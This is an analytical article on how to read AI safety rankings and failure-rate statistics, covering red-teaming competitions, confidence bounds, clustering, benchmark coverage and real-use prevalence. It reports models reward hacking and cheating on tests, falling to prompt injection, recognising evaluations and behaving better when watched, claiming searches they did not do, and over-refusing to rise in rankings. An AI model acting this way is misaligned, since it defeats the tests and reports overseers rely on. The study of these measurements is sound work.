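| Gray Swan, reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google), 62.8% |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia), 94.3% |
| Gray Swan competition, breaks per attempt | GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI), 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia), 11.4% |
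| CheatBench, cheating | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 11% | Grok (xAI), 78% |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each come first on at least one test. A customer whose agent reads email from strangers should care most about prompt injection, where Google leads. A customer whose agent writes and tests software may care more about cheating.

Google is also near the bottom for cheating, but with a different model. On Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark, Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The gap between Google's own models is larger than the gap between many companies, so a ranking of developers depends on which model represents each one.

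The two cheating tests also give different results for OpenAI. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the second most honest model on CheatBench, with a cheating rate of 39%, so any OpenAI model in that comparison cheated at least that often. On Gray Swan's benchmark, OpenAI's best model cheated in under 1% of runs. The tests use different tasks and may cover different OpenAI models, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out only in November.

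Some orderings hold across tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6.2 Sol, and Sol better than Gemini 4 Neon, on reward hacking and on safeguards against both chemical and biological misuse. Nvidia's Nemotron was the weakest model in both attack tests above. iAfrica reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. But a company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, so its product may be safer than the model in the ranking.

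### What no failures in 1,500 tries can show

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no general failures in 1,500 attacks, but their true failure rates may still be above zero. A model that fails on 0.2% of independent attacks has about a 5% chance (0.998^1,500) of not failing in 1,500 attacks.

A result with no failures would be even less likely at any higher rate, so statisticians call 0.2% the upper 95% confidence bound. The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating this bound, which is about 3/n after n independent tries with no failures. For 1,500 tries, that is 3/1,500, or 0.2%.

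An attacker who made another 1,500 attacks of the same kind on a model with that rate would expect three successes. Readers also can't use the zeros to rank the two models. One could have a true rate of 0.02% and the other 0.0002%, a hundredfold difference, and both would probably still score zero.

The bound also applies only to what the tester counted. In FAR.AI's test, it limits the share of attacks that work on more than three quarters of requests, not the share of requests that get a harmful answer. The 1,500 attacks were of two kinds, which should have separate bounds of 0.3% for the 1,000 random attacks and 0.6% for the 500 expert-guided ones.

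A cost estimate also needs care when it comes from a test in which every attack failed, because the average cost of a successful attack may be lower than the total spent. Suppose 1,500 attacks cost $10 each, or $15,000 in total, and all fail. If the true success rate is 0.2%, an attacker needs 500 tries on average, which would cost $5,000. If FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 is what its whole search cost, the average cost of finding a general failure could be about a third of that. That would still be roughly 80 times the cost for Grok 4.5, so the broad ranking holds.

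### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three assumes future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Real attackers notice what nearly worked and try more of it, so their chance of success can rise as they go.

In FAR.AI's test, random attacks caused general failures in Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.8% of the time (18 of 1,000), while expert-guided attacks did so 46% of the time (231 of 500). Using the random attacks to predict how the model would fare against experts would have given a failure rate about 25 times too low. The two models that withstood every attack in the test may have no such gap, but their zeros don't rule one out, because FAR.AI deliberately excluded some kinds of attack.

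Counting tries is also harder when attackers learn. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the response to the last, has run one trial. To get a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different expert or a fresh random starting point, and carry nothing over. By this rule, 1,500 messages from ten experts who worked separately are ten trials. If all ten experts failed, the upper bound on an expert's chance of success would be about 26%, not 0.2%. (The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

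In Gray Swan's November competition, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants, had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. The 2.8% rate therefore doesn't describe the typical participant, who never succeeded, or the skilled minority.

### Many runs of few scenarios

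Tries can also depend on each other when nobody adapts (statisticians call this clustering), because testers often run the same scenario many times or write many versions of one prompt.

Suppose a tester runs an agent 40 times in each of 25 scenarios, for 1,000 runs in total. The agent cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, so its cheating rate is 4%. If the tester treats the runs as 1,000 independent tries, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.8% to 5.2%. But the agent's behaviour depended entirely on the scenario, so the runs amount to one failure in 25 tries, which gives an interval of 0.1% to 20%.

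Most agents are less consistent than this. A standard correction uses the intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if runs in the same scenario are no more alike than runs in different ones, and 1 if they always turn out the same. With m runs per scenario, the effective number of independent runs is:

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

| ρ | 25 scenarios, 40 runs each | 25 scenarios, 80 runs each | 50 scenarios, 20 runs each |
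|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 204 | 225 | 345 |
| 0.3 | 79 | 81 | 149 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

When ρ is 0.3, doubling the runs in each scenario adds the equivalent of only two independent runs. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over twice as many scenarios nearly doubles the information. Kaur warns that the formula is an approximation and recommends calculating the published interval with a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

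This matters to anyone who treats the 25 scenarios as a sample of the situations in which an agent might cheat, as most readers of a ranking do. Someone who wants to know only how an agent behaves in those scenarios can ignore it, because more runs will always measure that more precisely. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a small test of OpenAI and Anthropic models with four scenarios, found that its results were highly sensitive to changes in the prompts.

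Gray Swan's overview gives average rates without confidence intervals, but arithmetic shows which gaps could depend on a single scenario. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, almost exactly what a model would score if it always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and almost never in the rest. Replacing one scenario could therefore erase its gap with GPT-6.2 Astra. Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, which requires cheating in at least 13 scenarios, so replacing one would not bring it close to the leaders.

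Clustering can also make a published figure ambiguous. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an old model. Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts produced at least one harmful response. That is 1.2% of prompts, but the share of responses that were harmful matters more to users. The card doesn't give that share, and the number of harmful responses could be anywhere from four to 20.

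### Intervals for differences and for ranks

A ranking compares models, so the most useful interval is the one around the difference between two of them. Suppose chatbot A fails on 20 of 1,000 independent prompts and chatbot B fails on 36 of another 1,000. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 3.0 points. This interval excludes zero, so the test provides evidence that B is worse. Many readers would conclude that the chatbots might be equally safe if they saw only the separate 95% intervals, because these overlap, at about 1.1% to 2.9% for A and 2.4% to 4.8% for B.

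For the true rates to be equal, both measured rates would have to be wrong in opposite directions, which is less likely than one being wrong. If both chatbots answer the same prompts, a tester can often narrow the interval for the difference between their rates further by comparing them prompt by prompt, because prompts that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

Comparing every pair of models in a long table also produces false differences. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so even if all twenty were equally safe, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would find about nine or ten "significant" differences.

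Ranks are even less certain than scores. In "League Tables and Their Limitations" (1996), the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued that league tables of schools and hospitals should show the uncertainty in each institution's rank, which is often too large to tell most institutions apart.

A statistician can find an interval for a model's rank by simulating the ranking many times. Each simulation draws a plausible true failure rate for every model, given its test results, and ranks the models by those rates. The interval covers the middle 95% of the model's simulated ranks. The table shows approximate results for five invented chatbots, each tested on 1,000 independent prompts.

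| Chatbot | Failures | Rank in the table | 95% interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 24 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| E | 60 | 5 | 5 to 5 |

The other two chatbots, C and D, had 28 and 32 failures. The test clearly shows that E is the worst, but it gives only modest evidence that A is the best, since there is roughly a one-in-four chance that B is safer. An accurate summary would put A, B, C and D in one group and E in another.

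Gray Swan's reward-hacking results should probably be grouped in a similar way, although only the scores for each scenario could show where to divide the groups. It is also unclear which model had the lowest rate. News reports say it was GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, but Gray Swan's press release gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five other models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The press release describes those five models' rates as the lowest, but at least one of them, at 9.5%, cheated more often than Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%.

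### How much evidence a clean result supplies

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculates when a clean red-teaming result is informative by comparing how likely that result would be under two hypothetical failure rates, one half the other. Kaur rejects the conclusion of some critics that red-teaming numbers are nearly worthless.

A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 0.5% chance of no failures on a benchmark of 520 prompts, and a model with a rate of 0.5% has a 7.4% chance. A clean result is therefore about 14 times as likely for the safer model, which makes it strong evidence for the lower rate. But if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, so a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely for the safer model and barely helps to tell the two apart.

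The number of independent prompts a tester needs grows in proportion as failures become rarer:

| True failure rate | Prompts needed for at least one failure to be 95% likely | Prompts for a clean result to favour half that rate by 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

How to interpret a single failure in 520 prompts also depends on the failure rate being tested for. At 0.1%, one failure is stronger evidence of danger than no failures would be of safety. At 1%, one failure favours the safer hypothesis, because a model with that rate would be expected to fail about five times. For catastrophic misuse, where a failure rate of one in 100,000 might be too high, Kaur concludes that testers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

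Skilled red teaming is one possible shared test. Suppose an expert campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, that failure is nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. According to Kaur, a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to supply as much evidence about whether a model's failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. But if the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely for a safe model. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a test can tell safe models from unsafe ones. To find out, testers need to try the same campaign on a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur says that labs routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

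Kaur also audited eight existing test suites to see whether they could detect that one model fails half as often as another. If the worse model fails 1% of the time, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% for a suite with 250 prompts to 59% for one with 2,100. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, has a 19% chance. To reach 80%, a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. When the worse model fails 8% of the time, half the suites are large enough.

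The audit measures the size of these suites, not their quality. Kaur assumed the failure rates and treated the prompts as independent, so real suites with many similar prompts would do worse. One of the eight suites measures over-refusal and another consists of multiple-choice questions, so they fit poorly with tests of harmful responses. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on AI safety, only one result was reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tries, and none came with the information needed to correct for clustering.

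### A race to be safer, or a race to pass the test

Both FAR.AI and Gray Swan hope their rankings will change what developers do. FAR.AI wants to turn security into "a race worth winning", and Kolter told reporters he hopes for a "race to the top". Car crash-test ratings offer some encouragement. When Euro NCAP began publishing them in 1997, manufacturers complained that no car could achieve the top rating, but a Volvo did so five months later.

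There are signs that AI developers can catch up just as quickly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July results from a benchmark on which attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from any other developer. By December, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark with 2.3%. But Gray Swan's changelog refers to version 2.0 of its benchmark, so the two sets of results may come from different attacks. Google also had good commercial reasons to fix the problem without any ranking, and the tracker did not yet exist.

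Developers may, however, train their models to pass the test. A developer can improve its rank by teaching a model to refuse the tester's particular attacks, even if similar attacks still work. It can also make the model refuse more requests of all kinds, because a ranking based only on attacks does not penalise refusing harmless requests.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest reported cheating rate, and recognising the test may be part of the reason, but nobody has shown that it affected Gray Swan's results.

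The harm done by training to the test depends on what the test is for. FAR.AI published a minimal standard alongside its leaderboard, made up of known attacks that other developers already defend against. A company that trains its model to meet that standard still fixes weaknesses that real attackers could exploit. But its score is then a poor basis for estimating how often the model would fail against attacks outside the standard.

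Testers can limit the problem by keeping some test material secret. Gray Swan does not publish its benchmark items, and FAR.AI plans to raise its standard as attacks change. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold secret test sets, and that testers report results on familiar and new kinds of attack separately. Suppose our chatbot's attack success rate falls from 15% to 3% on the attacks that a tester has used all year. The chatbot has probably become safer if the rate also falls to 4% on attacks the developer has never seen, but if that rate is still 14%, the developer has mostly just made the chatbot resist the familiar attacks.

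## From test scores to failure rates in real use

Even a test made up of attacks that a developer has never seen measures only how its model responds to those attacks. A parent or a hospital manager may care more about prevalence, the share of real conversations or actions in which a given failure occurs.

Our chatbot had an attack success rate of 15% after repeated attempts. Suppose one real conversation in 10,000 contains an equally determined attempt at a similar goal. If the chatbot fails in 15% of those conversations and in no others, the prevalence of failures is 0.0015%, or 15 in a million. Both figures are correct, but the prevalence depends heavily on what users ask for, which the test did not measure.

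### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

Testers choose hard prompts because easy ones reveal little about a good model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company's mental-health tests use examples picked because they are likely to produce a bad response, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. If testers replace their prompts whenever a new model handles them well, the failure rate can stay at 10% for years while the models improve.

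*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compares GPT-5.4's results on prompts that had previously caused failures with its failures in real ChatGPT conversations. The table gives five of the paper's nine categories of forbidden content.

| Kind of failure | Failure rate on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
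|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The failure rate on hard prompts is about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for graphic violence, so no single conversion factor would turn one column into the other. On the hard prompts, the model fails more often on graphic violence than on sexual content, but in real use failures involving sexual content are eight times as common. The test found no failures for non-violent crime, although the model did fail in real conversations.

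### What 210 benchmarks measure

Most safety benchmarks were not designed to estimate how often failures occur in real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) cover only predefined risks, using fixed triggers such as a list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already expect, and five test for problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely covered in safety tests. Only two look for risks nobody had anticipated. A failure that is common in real use can therefore be missing from nearly every benchmark.

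The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) report a pass or fail rate as their main or only safety result. A mildly insulting reply and working instructions for a weapon may each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

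Pass or fail scoring is less of an obstacle to estimating prevalence than the choice of prompts, because prevalence is also measured by counting failures. Test length is another obstacle, because in 68% of the benchmarks the model answers a single message with no earlier conversation, while many real failures may depend on what the user and the chatbot have already said.

### Weighting failures by what people ask for

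Yu and colleagues propose a simple way to bring a benchmark score closer to real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of such requests in real use

If a chatbot refuses 90% of requests for scam messages, and such requests make up 0.1% of its traffic, it will write an estimated one scam message for every 10,000 requests it receives (0.10 × 0.001).

They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The last column below shows their results recalculated.

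| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Printed result | Result from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The last two printed results do not match the formula. The study's appendix swaps the two refusal rates, giving 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence. Those rates produce results of 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence, so some figures in the main table are probably in the wrong rows. The printed results show violence as the more frequent problem, but the formula shows sexual content as more frequent with either set of refusal rates, by a factor of about six with the main table's rates and about ten with the appendix's.

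Weighting can also change which model looks safer. Yu and colleagues say that their method preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one category but not always for the total. Across these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests on average, and a small version of Meta's Llama 3 refused 83%. After weighting by how common each category is in WildChat, the estimated failures add up to 2.0% of all requests for Opus and 1.4% for Llama. Opus has the higher total because it refused fewer requests for sexual content than Llama did, and sexual content is by far the most common of the four categories.

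The formula assumes that a model fails as often on real requests in a category as on the benchmark's prompts, which may be much harder or easier. It also has the weaknesses of refusal as a measure of safety. By this formula, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would produce sexual content in response to nearly 3% of all requests. Williams and colleagues counted forbidden sexual content in between 0.05% and 0.11% of replies from four later OpenAI models. The models, users and definitions differ, so this gap does not measure the formula's error. Measuring that error requires comparing an estimate with real conversations from the same model.

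### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues tested a method that allows such a check. Their deployment simulation forecasts a new model's failure rates before release by having it reply to users of the previous model:

1. They take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
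2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders check the reply for each kind already on a list. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
4. After release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user spent three messages discussing a tax form with the old model and then asked it to look up a figure online. The new model receives the whole conversation up to and including that request. If it claims to have searched when it has not, the grader records a failure. No tester had to think of combining tax forms with false claims about searching.

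The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders covered 20 categories, including nine kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI also tests with hard prompts.

For those nine categories, the researchers checked whether each method had correctly predicted if a failure would become more or less common from one model to the next. They focused on the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Across all 27 cases, including small changes that may be partly chance, the gap was narrower: the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the hard prompts in 16 (59%).

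Six of the hard prompts' predictions for the larger changes were wrong, and three of those six concerned extremism. The hard-prompt test recorded no extremist responses from any model, so it could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. In real use, extremist replies rose from about 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. With those three cases excluded, the simulation was still more accurate, with nine of the remaining ten predictions correct, compared with seven for the hard prompts.

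The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves, and most forecasts were within two to five times the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to show that one model fails 30% less often than another.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall when the behaviour became about three times as common.

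Williams and colleagues traced most of their biggest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools worked. They found this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and comparing the results with its real failure rates. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in users' requests between the two models mattered less.

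The simulation did no better than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate overall. They were closer in eight of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. A developer would do better to use the simulation for categories where the rate will change a lot and the old rate for the rest, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

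The study is also OpenAI's account of its own method and models. The researchers revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real failure rates. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published the unfavourable result, along with errors they later corrected. But an outsider could not repeat the main test without OpenAI's private conversations.

Simulations usually miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Hard prompts and skilled attackers are still better for finding such failures, though their results don't measure how often the failures occur in real use.

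### When a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 to another copy of the model and asked it to tell tests from real use. For every kind of conventional test, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file named "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

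That experiment shows what a model can recognise when asked. To find out what it notices while working, the researchers also searched its written reasoning for statements that it was in a test. Such statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, depending on the test, and in 0.018% of real conversations. For the simulated conversations, this rate and the other measures of awareness were all within 2.6 times the figures for real use.

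*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting results on how much models' behaviour changes when they are aware of being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements raised refusal rates for the open model Kimi K2.5, and Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test.

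Reading a model's reasoning may not answer the question, because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it there. In an experiment described in the same summary, researchers trained models on invented documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever stating that they were in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

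A comparison between developers can mislead if one model recognises the test more often than another. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 2% of certain requests in real use. The first recognises 80% of the test prompts and never fails on those, while the second recognises none. Their measured failure rates will be 0.4% and 2%, so the first will look five times as safe, even if both are tested on identical prompts.

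### Public conversations for outside testers

Because OpenAI's conversations are private, outsiders who want to replay real chats can use WildChat, a public set from 2023 and 2024. Researchers collected it by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let their anonymised chats be published. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the failures with those in real use.

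Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in about 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to show broadly which failures are common, but not to rank models with similar failure rates.

Anyone can test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same WildChat conversations, whereas each company's own traffic comes from different users with different requests. However, Williams and colleagues checked the method only against OpenAI's models, and WildChat may suit those best because its users were talking to ChatGPT. Anthropic (2026) found that WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does.

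In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, study roughly 250,000 Claude conversations each. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only combined results. They had first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

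The groups studied subjects such as productivity and users' feelings, not how common failures are. But this arrangement could compare developers if several companies let one outside group ask the same questions about their traffic. The questions would need careful wording. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation and doesn't allow an answer such as "no issues", Claude will find one each time. This would greatly overstate how often things go wrong.

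### Giving both systems the same mix of requests

Even if two companies measure their failure rates in real use accurately, comparing those rates can rank their systems in the wrong order, because their users ask for different things. The next table compares two invented systems. System B fails twice as often as system A on both ordinary requests and sensitive ones, such as questions about suicide or weapons.

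| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on ordinary requests | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Failure rate on sensitive requests | 1% | 2% |
| Share of requests that are sensitive | 5% | 1% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.0595% | 0.0398% |
| Overall rate if 3% were sensitive for both | 0.0397% | 0.0794% |

A's overall rate is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1%, or 0.0595%. B's is 0.99 × 0.02% + 0.01 × 2%, or 0.0398%. B fails twice as often as A on each kind of request, but its overall rate is a third lower because fewer of its users ask about sensitive subjects.

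Standardisation means recalculating both rates as if the two systems had served the same mix of uses. If 3% of each system's requests are sensitive, A's rate is 0.0397% and B's is 0.0794%, so B's is again twice as high. Public health statisticians use the same method to compare death rates between towns with older and younger populations.

The choice of 3% does not affect the ranking here, because A is better on both kinds of request. If each system were better on one kind, the ranking would depend on the share of requests that were sensitive. Suppose A failed on 0.01% of ordinary requests and 2% of sensitive ones, while B failed on 0.03% of ordinary requests and 1% of sensitive ones. A would have the lower overall failure rate if fewer than about 2% of requests were sensitive, and B would otherwise. A school and a crisis charity could then reasonably choose different systems, provided the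 developers published the separate rates.

Standardisation also requires both developers to mean the same thing by "sensitive". Suppose the developer of system B in the table uses a filter that labels 3% of requests as sensitive when only 1% are. The extra requests are ordinary ones on which B seldom fails, so its published failure rate on "sensitive" requests drops from 2% to about 0.68%. B now appears to handle these requests better than A, which fails on 1% of them.

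Standardisation can leave differences within each group. If people seeking forbidden help learn that one chatbot is easier to persuade, they may switch and bring more persistent requests to it. Its sensitive requests would then be harder to handle safely than its competitor's. Testing both models on the same conversations avoids this difference, and outsiders can do this with WildChat, but the results apply only to similar conversations.

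### What two published prevalences must have in common

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This figure describes what users said. It helps to estimate the share of sensitive traffic, which is needed for standardisation, but it is not a failure rate because it does not measure how often ChatGPT responded badly.

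OpenAI reported an estimated 65% reduction in the rate of ChatGPT responses that fell short of its standards. A reduction of that size could take a failure rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, so readers cannot use it to compare ChatGPT with another product.

A post by Anthropic on users' wellbeing reports test results on the same subject but gives no rate for real conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk and in 86% of longer simulated conversations. When it continued real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, it responded appropriately 91% of the time. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt that claude.ai uses. OpenAI's updated GPT-5 also scored 91% on the company's own hard test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, but the two scores can't be compared because the tests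 are different.

Both companies have published some figures from real use, but these do not match either.

| Published figure | Unit | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (OpenAI) | Weekly user | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
| 0.05% (OpenAI) | Message | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
| 3.7 per 100,000 (Williams and colleagues) | Reply from GPT-5.4 | Unsafe help with suicide or self-harm |
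| Under 10% (Anthropic) | Coaching or counselling conversation | Claude resisting a user's request |

Only the third figure is a failure rate. Claude's resistance in the last row is usually a safety measure, such as declining to give dangerous weight-loss advice.

Two developers' figures are comparable only if they match in several ways, including the unit. The unit matters because a user who sends 100 messages in a week has 100 chances to be counted in a per-user rate. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages but in 0.07% of weekly users. If a competitor reported 0.02% of messages, its rate would be twice OpenAI's but would look lower next to OpenAI's figure for users.

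Failure rates need to cover similar products to be comparable. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the API, coding products, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Anthropic's pilot also left out its Team, Enterprise and API customers. A rate that includes business customers may be lower simply because people ask different things at work.

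Detection methods also have to match, because false alarms distort rates most when true cases are rare. Two developers whose users are equally likely to be in crisis can report very different rates if one flags messages more readily. Using human raters does not remove the problem, since the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

Developers can use the same name for failures they define differently. Williams and colleagues count a "fabricated fact" only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its private reasoning that it is not. GPT-5.4 did this in 322 of every 100,000 replies. A developer that counted every false statement would probably report a much higher rate for the same model. Outsiders who cannot read the model's reasoning could not apply OpenAI's definition.

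The dates should match as well. In the ChatGPT data, failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt and other settings. A developer that published only its best week could report a large improvement without changing its model.

Social media companies faced many of these choices earlier. Meta and YouTube both check samples of views to estimate how much of what people see breaks their rules, so a post that a million people see counts for more than one that nobody reads. For the last months of 2020, Meta estimated that hate speech made up about 0.08% of views on Facebook, and YouTube estimated that videos that broke its rules made up 0.16% to 0.18% of views. These figures are useful for following each platform over time, but ranking the platforms by them would mean comparing one kind of violation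 on Facebook with many kinds on YouTube.

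## Incidents and harms per unit of use

Prevalence figures count failures, and many failures harm nobody. Readers who care about harm often turn to incident counts instead. Such a count is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

An incident rate divides the number of incidents by the exposure, which is the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in its first year, and one in 100,000 leads to harm. If 5% of those 100 harms reach an incident database, the database gains five reports. In the second year, people have 40 million conversations and one in 200,000 leads to harm. Newspapers also cover AI harms more, so 10% of the 200 harms reach the database, which gains 20 reports. Reports have quadrupled and total harms have doubled, even though the rate of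 harm per conversation has halved.

### How the denominator decides the trend

Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, publishes a count of each year's incidents from the AI Incident Database. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives the counts as 149 for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and describes them as severe underestimates. The 2025 count is 2.4 times the 2023 count.

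Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users increased about sixfold, from 140 million in January 2024 to around 850 million in December 2025 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Reports per ChatGPT user therefore fell by about 60%. This ratio is only an illustration, not a harm rate, because the database also covers systems unrelated to ChatGPT, such as facial recognition, and nobody knows what share of harms it captures.

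The trend depends on the denominator. Reports rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, from 233 to 362. Character AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, grew by 61%, from 28 million to 45 million monthly users, so total reports per Character AI user hardly changed. If ChatGPT grew steadily between its published figures, its average number of weekly users rose by about 160%, and total reports per ChatGPT user fell by about 40%.

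A denominator is most useful when it counts the activity in which the harm could happen. For suicides linked to chatbots, that would be conversations about suicide. If a million people started using a chatbot only for recipes, the rate of suicides per user would fall even though the risk to existing users had not changed.

### What one database entry stands for

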